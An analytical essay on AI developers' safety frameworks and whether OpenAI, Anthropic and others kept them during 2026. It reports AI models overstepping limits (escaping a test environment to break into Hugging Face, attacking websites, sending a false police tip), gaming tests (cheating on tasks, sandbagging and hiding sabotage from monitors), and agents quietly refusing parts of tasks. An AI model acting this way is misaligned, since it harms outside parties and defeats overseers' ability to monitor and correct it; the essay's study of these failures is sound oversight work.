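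Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol on this version and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

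OpenAI concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model was Critical. The results it described came from a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, whereas the Critical threshold refers to "many" systems and to flaws of every severity. OpenAI evidently used its judgement, which seems to have made it more cautious in this case.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Its framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no passing score. In a test of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, although OpenAI had other safeguards, including automated filters, monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. In separate tests, OpenAI gave the models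 very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra did better than Sol on most safety measures but was harder to monitor. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. The framework requires the case for a Critical model's safeguards to hold up against any such ability that OpenAI discovers. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Both points are relevant, but the framework gives readers no way to tell whether they are enough to meet that requirement.

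The framework is clearer about who makes the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and can do so without waiting for the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI's statements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September give the company's conclusions but don't mention the group's recommendation. OpenAI had promised to publish its reasoning for a release, but had made no such promise about the group's advice.

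The last part is the published report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on the day of the release, so the public received it only after the decision to release the model had been made. It has chapters on alignment, monitoring and the results under the Preparedness Framework, and it includes tests by outside organisations.

### When a halt ends

The strongest wording in OpenAI's framework concerns Critical models. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. The company itself writes the standard for ending the halt. The April 2025 framework describes safeguards for High models in detail but contains no equivalent for Critical ones.

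OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It apparently didn't interpret "halt further development" as a ban on all work on the model.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new security and monitoring requirements for training. The statement of 1 September added that safeguards for such a model had to stop attackers from using Astra to break into well-protected systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by Astra itself. In the same statement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so outsiders had no time to ask whether the standard was strict enough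 before OpenAI announced that Astra had met it.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it seems not to have done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, and Astra came out 16 days later. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its training safeguards, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Missing an expectation isn't the same as breaking a commitment, so outsiders need to check whether the company committed to an action or only expected to take it.

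### Commitments, goals and recommendations

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, a distinction it draws more openly than OpenAI does. It argued that a single careful developer can't keep the world safe if others race ahead, and that pausing alone could let the least careful companies set the pace. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

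Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap falls somewhere between the two. The company publishes goals for improving its safeguards and grades its own progress, but it calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them.

These short quotations from the two frameworks show how much the wording varies:

| Wording | Kind of statement | Could an outsider check it? |
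|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Commitment | Yes, from the publication dates |
| Anthropic: unredacted reports go to "at least 200" employees | Commitment | Only with help from staff or an auditor |
| Anthropic: "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" | Goal | Partly, by comparing the goals with later updates |
| Anthropic: "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" | Recommendation to the industry | No, because readers may disagree about what is strong |
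| Anthropic: "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" | Expectation | Not without agreeing on what meets them |
| OpenAI: "halt further development" | Commitment with a condition | Only partly, because training happens in private |
| OpenAI: "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Commitment | No, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient |

The easiest promises to check mostly concern procedure. Readers can tell from the date whether Anthropic published a risk report on time, but not whether the report's conclusion is right. Similarly, a company can hold privacy training every year without collecting any less data. A developer could keep every procedural promise and still misjudge the danger, although regular reports at least give critics something to examine.

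Even a numerical threshold can leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, better hardware and better methods normally multiply effective computing power by 3 × 3 = 9 in a year. At double the speed, two years of progress fit into one, so the figure becomes 9 × 9 = 81.

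Outsiders can't measure most of this, because they don't know how fast the company's unreleased models are improving or how much of the work AI does. Anthropic has also found the threshold hard to define, and revised the wording in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, a company whose AI tools greatly speed up research hasn't crossed the threshold if overall progress stays steady because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well continue. Someone who worries about how much AI research already depends on AI might prefer to draw the line earlier.

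Both companies also make exceptions or promises that depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must judge that this won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders can check for an announcement, but they would struggle to compare the safeguards.

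Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it lacks a strong safety argument and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It makes a similar promise for when every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. Neither promise applies in the situation Anthropic considers likely, where several companies are racing and some are careless. The company says it might still choose to pause.

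### Why vague wording is attractive

Precise promises make failures easy to find. Anthropic's early policy called for new tests every three months. In a 2024 self-review that is still online (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that one round was three days late. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. A review could not measure a shortfall that precisely if the promise were to reduce a risk "sufficiently".

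*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, made a similar point. It praised the new version's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra release supports this criticism, because OpenAI published many test results but its framework didn't state beforehand which results would prevent a release.

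Anthropic defends flexible wording by arguing that a fixed list of controls is "overly rigid" when nobody knows what future models will be able to do. OpenAI could reasonably say the same about Astra, since it added some of the protections in response to the Hugging Face incident, which it hadn't foreseen in 2025. But a developer can keep its choice of safeguards flexible and still publish the results they must achieve. For cyber misuse, it could publish a minimum refusal rate under attack, set before the tests begin.

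### What the scores measure

Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' framework documents against criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. The median score was 18%. A hypothetical framework that matched the best existing one on each criterion would have scored just over 50%.

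Most companies could therefore improve their documents greatly by borrowing from each other. But even the combined framework would score far below the maximum, so some of what other industries expect appears in none of the frameworks. How serious this is depends on the criteria. A young field may not be able to quantify risk as an aircraft maker can, though that is also a reason for outsiders to trust its frameworks less.

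These scores don't directly measure conduct. A company would score well for an excellent document that nobody follows and badly for a thin one, however careful its engineers are. OpenAI's 2025 framework would lose marks for lacking a Critical standard even though the company later added many safeguards for Astra.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies on areas including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, no company received an overall grade above C+. The experts relied largely on published material and companies' questionnaire answers, so a low grade can reflect either poor practice or a lack of disclosure. Nondisclosure is a fair reason to trust a company less, but it isn't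 evidence that the company skipped a test.

### Whom developers want to reassure

OpenAI says in its framework that accountability is needed so that "the public, governments, and our industry peers can trust" it to follow the policy. This is direct evidence that the company uses the document as a signal and that these three groups are among its audiences.

AI developers now write separate documents for governments. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk levels for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU code. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. The legal duty seems to have led OpenAI to bring back a related subject that it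 had chosen to handle outside its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic likewise deals with California's requirements in separate documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. California can penalise a developer for departing from the framework the law requires, but breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not lead to that penalty. Readers therefore have to compare the policy with the separate documents to find out which promises are enforceable.

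Rival developers are also an audience for these frameworks. Anthropic hopes that visible safety work will help prevent a "race to the bottom", and some of its promises depend on rivals showing that they are careful. In its framework, OpenAI credits Anthropic with the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta with helping shape its criteria for choosing risks. Companies evidently read and copy each other's frameworks. Copying can spread good practice, but it can also make frameworks look alike while companies' practices differ, as Meyer and Rowan argued about other organisations.

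Employees are better placed than any other audience to check the promises. Anthropic shares nearly complete risk reports with most of its staff, lets them report violations anonymously, and says it won't use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A false claim is riskier for a company when its employees know what the framework says and can see that practice is different. But employees may have shares or careers that depend on the company's success, which gives them a reason to stay quiet.

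Neither framework names customers or investors among the people it should reassure. Customers may still learn something from the safeguards. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In its own research, it estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A careless developer would have good reason to avoid these delays and the extra computing, and users can notice when a check interrupts their work.

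## Whether AI developers' conduct has matched their frameworks

When an AI developer's conduct doesn't match its framework, it can change its conduct or rewrite the framework, just as the online shop could remove the tracking tool or rewrite the privacy notice that left it out. The developer can also interpret the framework in a way that leaves no mismatch, and sometimes it meets a danger that the framework barely covers. All four have happened since 2025. Most of the known examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, probably in part because both publish a lot about their own conduct.

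### When developers changed their practice

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the protections include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. They also include limits on who can use a model without classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and stronger security. Anthropic activated them because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it hadn't shown that its model was this dangerous. Nine months later, it still lacked convincing evidence either way.

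Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy inside Anthropic and later led its rewrite, believes the company wouldn't have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without the policy. Many teams with different managers and priorities had to build the classifiers into the live product, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies that offer Claude to run the same checks. The published goal gave busy people a reason to cooperate. When someone suggested changing the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

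Karnofsky helped to design this kind of policy, so he has some stake in its success, but he also describes its problems. He isn't sure the classifiers were worth the effort. He recalls that staff disagreed about what the security part of ASL-3 required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others had a lower standard in mind. An outsider who read that Anthropic had met the ASL-3 standard couldn't have known which interpretation Anthropic meant.

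According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that it hadn't noticed, and it revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The company had changed its practice to fit its policy, at real expense, but for most of a year it was wrong about how well the change was working.

OpenAI's framework also appears to have changed its conduct in August 2026, when the company paused some work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, which is only partly right. OpenAI had promised extra safeguards during the development of any model that had reached the Critical level or that it forecast would reach it. Its promise to "halt further development" until it had specified Critical safeguards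 applied to models already at that level. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded only that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. So the framework required extra safeguards at that point, but arguably not a halt.

A stricter reader could argue that a company that can't rule out a Critical rating should act as if the model had reached it. On that reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written the new standards, but it paused only the activities that didn't yet meet its stronger security controls. The company did either more or less than it had promised, depending on the reading.

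OpenAI also faced pressures other than its framework. It attributed its separate two-week pause in some training to July's break-in at Hugging Face. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to the company about the break-in. Several senior safety staff had recently left. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, said that more researchers would have gone without a pause. The framework gave OpenAI a recognised name for the danger and a reason to act on it, but the company might have slowed down that month anyway.

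The pause is better evidence than a statement of concern because it held back OpenAI's work. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and eleven days after the first announcement many Astra workloads were still on hold. But the company released Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and its work on other research and products continued. A sceptical Business Insider journalist, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, suggested that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and also take credit for slowing them down.

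Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the pause was a good sign and a possible guide for the future. In her view, a developer should give itself enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, and the length of the delay matters less. That seems right, but it makes a pause hard to judge from outside, because whether four weeks is enough depends on whether the company finished the work.

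### When Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new versions in detail for the research organisation GovAI.

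| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't put the required safeguards in place | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Competitors have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts from a lower level and adds more if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| States might try to steal a very capable model | Security against them required at a future level | Recommended to the whole industry |
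| A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Regular report on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that the exception was in a footnote, and that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise without correcting it. People who treated the policy as a signal were therefore relying partly on a misunderstanding that suited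 the company.

The first of Karnofsky's three main reasons for the change is that the old policy distorted the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause, at great cost to the business. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure and wanted it gone.

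His second reason is that nobody knew how to meet the next set of requirements. They seemed to call for protection against state-backed attackers, possibly within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3 because it was hard but possible. The following level was so far out of reach that they had little idea what to do next.

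Third, he doubts that a pause by one company would make the world safer. He expects a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor persuade others that they are dangerous. A company that paused then might look alarmist and lose investors and researchers to rivals that carried on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar reason, telling TIME that the company couldn't make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

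The first of these reasons is the most useful for judging frameworks as signals. In the earlier example of the careless firm, a fine punished a false claim. Anthropic's old policy instead attached the heaviest consequences to an honest admission of danger, and Anthropic itself decided whether to make that admission. A very strict promise can therefore make a framework less informative if nobody outside the company can check the decision that triggers it. Karnofsky's account is unusually good evidence of this because he was describing pressure inside his own company. But it also supports his case for the change, so it isn't quite an admission against his interest.

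Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors wouldn't accept promises that hurt returns. Gallagher, who quotes them, works with the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She thinks the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, not because its requirements were wrong. She accepts that the competitive pressure was real and concludes that someone other than the companies should write the rules.

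Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable as they studied Anthropic's new policy. They point out that the company kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. They also value the new risk reports and think it is "better to be honest about constraints" than to leave in place a promise the company won't keep. Still, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because reporting a high risk and justifying going ahead would attract much less attention than breaking a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

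In February, Karnofsky doubted that any leading developer would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra while its rivals carried on, but the delay was too short and too partial to prove him wrong. Anthropic said the same month that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Yet *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new monitoring system. Anthropic did this after dropping its general promise to pause, so the text of a company's policy may understate or overstate what the company will do.

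### Other changes to the text

OpenAI loosened its framework a year before Anthropic did. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier promised not to release any model posing more than a "medium risk". Under the April 2025 version, it would consider releasing a model posing a critical risk if a rival had already released something similar. Safety experts disagreed about the update, and several praised the company for publishing it at all.

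Both companies also keep separate documents for California's SB 53. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI now names its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under the law, but still calls the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

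Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a compliance document separate from their main policy. California and the EU ask them to cover particular topics, and a company may not want to rewrite its main policy whenever a legislature acts. But the separation meant that Anthropic could drop its best-known promise in February without changing the document that California can enforce.

### When developers read the text narrowly

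The first public dispute under SB 53, about a few words in a table, followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The coding model was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cyber ability. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the misalignment safeguards that the company's framework required for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm by itself, for example by deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research.

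OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

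The words OpenAI relied on appear in the framework's column explaining why high cyber ability is dangerous. In the next column, which lists what the company must do, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model and doesn't mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the text was clear and that OpenAI should have followed it or changed it before the release. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who also follow the company closely, found it unambiguous too.

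The critics' reading is better, although OpenAI's isn't absurd. The same reading had appeared ten months before the dispute in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, qualified with "probably". The requirement also covers large-scale use inside the company, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and used other tests instead. Its defence therefore depended on a condition that wasn't in the list of requirements and that the company couldn't measure well.

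California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action seems to have followed. A penalty could have shown other developers how closely they have to follow what they have written. A public decision in OpenAI's favour would also have been useful, because readers would know how much weight to give an explanatory column.

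Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google interpreted this promise narrowly when it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems, on 12 February. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

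The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new risk evaluations. By Gallagher's account, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations and was satisfied with the results. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

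The timing makes her suspicion plausible but doesn't prove it. A model can score much higher on a reasoning test if its developer allows it more computing time per question. Google may also have kept its promise to evaluate the model, since it says it did. But outsiders had no results to read that week, and the company had initially argued that it didn't need new results.

xAI's case is easier to follow because its framework contained a number. In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company set a limit of 50% on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. She objects that a model which can act on a computer may be more dangerous if it lies, not less. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.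 A precise limit made the first mismatch obvious, as vague wording would not have done, but it also gave the company a number to aim for.

### Incidents that the frameworks barely covered

Some of the most serious events of 2026 happened before the models involved were released. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was actually isolated.

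OpenAI had designed its framework mainly to decide whether a model was safe to deploy. The framework required security controls for models rated High and safeguards for using them widely inside the company, but it isn't clear that a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and acknowledged afterwards that it hadn't monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

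After later tests, OpenAI reported that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. So the company already had protections that probably would have worked, but had not applied them where it was testing dangerous abilities. Someone who had studied OpenAI's safety measures for its customers could easily have thought too highly of those in its own laboratory.

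The incident also fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The head of Hugging Face called for a law requiring companies to disclose such attacks. About two and a half weeks later, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller competitors, but that they might still be needed.

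OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own past tests. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) counts 141,006 times that Claude had unintended internet access in one evaluation. In three of them, Claude attacked real websites. That is only about one in 47,000, but Anthropic didn't notice any of the three at the time. Axios points out that, unlike OpenAI's models, Claude hadn't broken out of a closed environment. Anthropic had given it internet access by mistake.

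In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, a model called Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a harmful package in the main public library of Python software. The model repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers changed the record to make this even clearer, it still took offensive actions. Anthropic published the transcript so others could study it. It also extended its monitoring to most other ways staff use its most capable models as agents.

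In October 2026, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, a smaller model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called Anthropic's two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

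None of these incidents clearly broke a commitment in either company's framework. Both companies had thought hard about which abilities would make a model dangerous, but much less about whether the environments where they tested those abilities were properly isolated. An auditor who checked only for compliance with the frameworks might have found little wrong.

### What insiders have disclosed

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long and contains more bad news about the company than most of its critics had found. The classifier gap is one example. Webull describes several others:

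- Claude agents refused parts of a task, and staff found out only when someone checked the work three days later.
- A fault in the training data taught Mythos 5 some bad behaviour directly, when the aim was to teach it to recognise that behaviour. Anthropic found and fixed this during training.
- In at least 2.7% of training episodes for two models, the model's written reasoning accidentally affected its reward.

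The last of these affects how well anyone can supervise a model, because developers read a model's reasoning to find out whether it is planning something harmful. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide its plans. Anthropic aims to bring the figure below 0.1%.

*Anthropic Risk Report* calls some of these disclosures alarming but ends with a slightly better opinion of the company, because Anthropic hadn't been obliged to publish them. That is reasonable as long as Anthropic didn't leave out anything worse. The paper takes safety frameworks seriously but no longer literally. It expects a company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing it. OpenAI's decisions on Astra fit the second expectation, since they relied more on judgement than on the threshold's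 exact wording. Anthropic's rewording of its thresholds in 2026 may fit the first. One revised threshold for new biological weapons covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, which leaves out other ways it might help.

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The report doesn't show how many employees hold these views or that either company broke its framework, but it suggests that people with access to the models had less confidence in the safeguards than the published documents would give a reader.

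Staff departures are harder to interpret. Axios lists four senior people who had recently left OpenAI by August, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics, but does not report why they left. They may have objected to the company's conduct or had better offers.

No independent study seems to have interviewed the people who carry out AI safety frameworks. For GDPR, Saha and colleagues asked developers how a privacy notice became code, and Waldman watched a privacy team at work. The nearest equivalent for AI is Karnofsky's account of Anthropic, which is detailed and candid in places but comes from one senior person explaining a change he had wanted. Nobody has systematically asked the engineers who run the tests whether they had enough time, whether anyone overruled them, or whether they knew what the framework required. The GDPR interviews suggest that the engineers' answers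 would be the most useful.

### A wider count of promises kept

The individual cases can't show how often developers keep their promises, because people hear about a disputed release or a break-in but rarely about a test that went ahead as planned. A more systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025), scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft.

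OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study scores companies on an older set of promises, not on their safety frameworks, and it counts only what they had disclosed publicly. A company could get zero for security because it had done nothing, or because it had excellent security and didn't want to reveal details that could help thieves. A company could also score well and still have a serious security failure. OpenAI came first in 2025, and a year later its models escaped from a test environment that the company believed was isolated.

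## What outside reviewers of AI developers can see and have found

Researchers who score AI developers on what they publish can't tell a missing safeguard from a secret one. To do that, someone from outside has to see more than the public does. Several developers now allow this, and people tend to call all of the resulting work "auditing", although it covers four different activities:

- testing a model, by giving it tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves;
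- reviewing an argument, by reading the developer's written case that a risk is low and judging whether the evidence supports it;
- checking adherence, by comparing the promises in a framework with records of what staff did;
- inspecting internal systems, by examining logs, training data or monitoring tools directly.

Suppose a developer promises to monitor everything its strongest model does inside the company. Someone testing the model might find that it sometimes misbehaves, but wouldn't learn whether the developer was monitoring it. Someone reviewing the developer's argument could say whether the monitoring, if it worked as described, would make the risk acceptable. Someone checking adherence would ask for records showing that the monitoring ran as promised. An inspector could compare those records with the systems and look for work that the monitoring never covered.

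Model testing is the most established of the four. OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models before release since GPT-4, and the subjects tested for GPT-5 included scheming, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Tests at that stage couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, had an interest in making this case because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

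### METR's pilot review

The most detailed public reviews of a developer's safety argument come from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning its successors' training data.

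METR read the full report, including the passages that Anthropic planned to remove from the public version, along with a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams and sample data from earlier tests. It then gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic let it contact staff privately, but METR had done only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

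METR agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that acting on a bad goal might not take complex reasoning, so training could have taught the model to do it without writing its reasoning down. The model might also learn to recognise tests this way. METR thought this unlikely in a model of such limited ability, but became slightly less confident in the conclusion.

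An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report, METR listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to hide its plans. METR's request for details prompted Anthropic to investigate further. Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and rewrote parts of its report.

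METR had to take some things on trust, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic published a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. METR began its official review the next day, so its comments could improve only later versions of the report.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of its internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR doesn't mention any staff interviews in its description of the process this time.

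METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was not part of Anthropic's argument, and it would not exist for a model the company had just finished.

One of METR's two main objections was that Anthropic's tests might not detect a model that behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it hadn't checked the two in exactly the same way.

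The other objection concerned a survey of 16 employees, which was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

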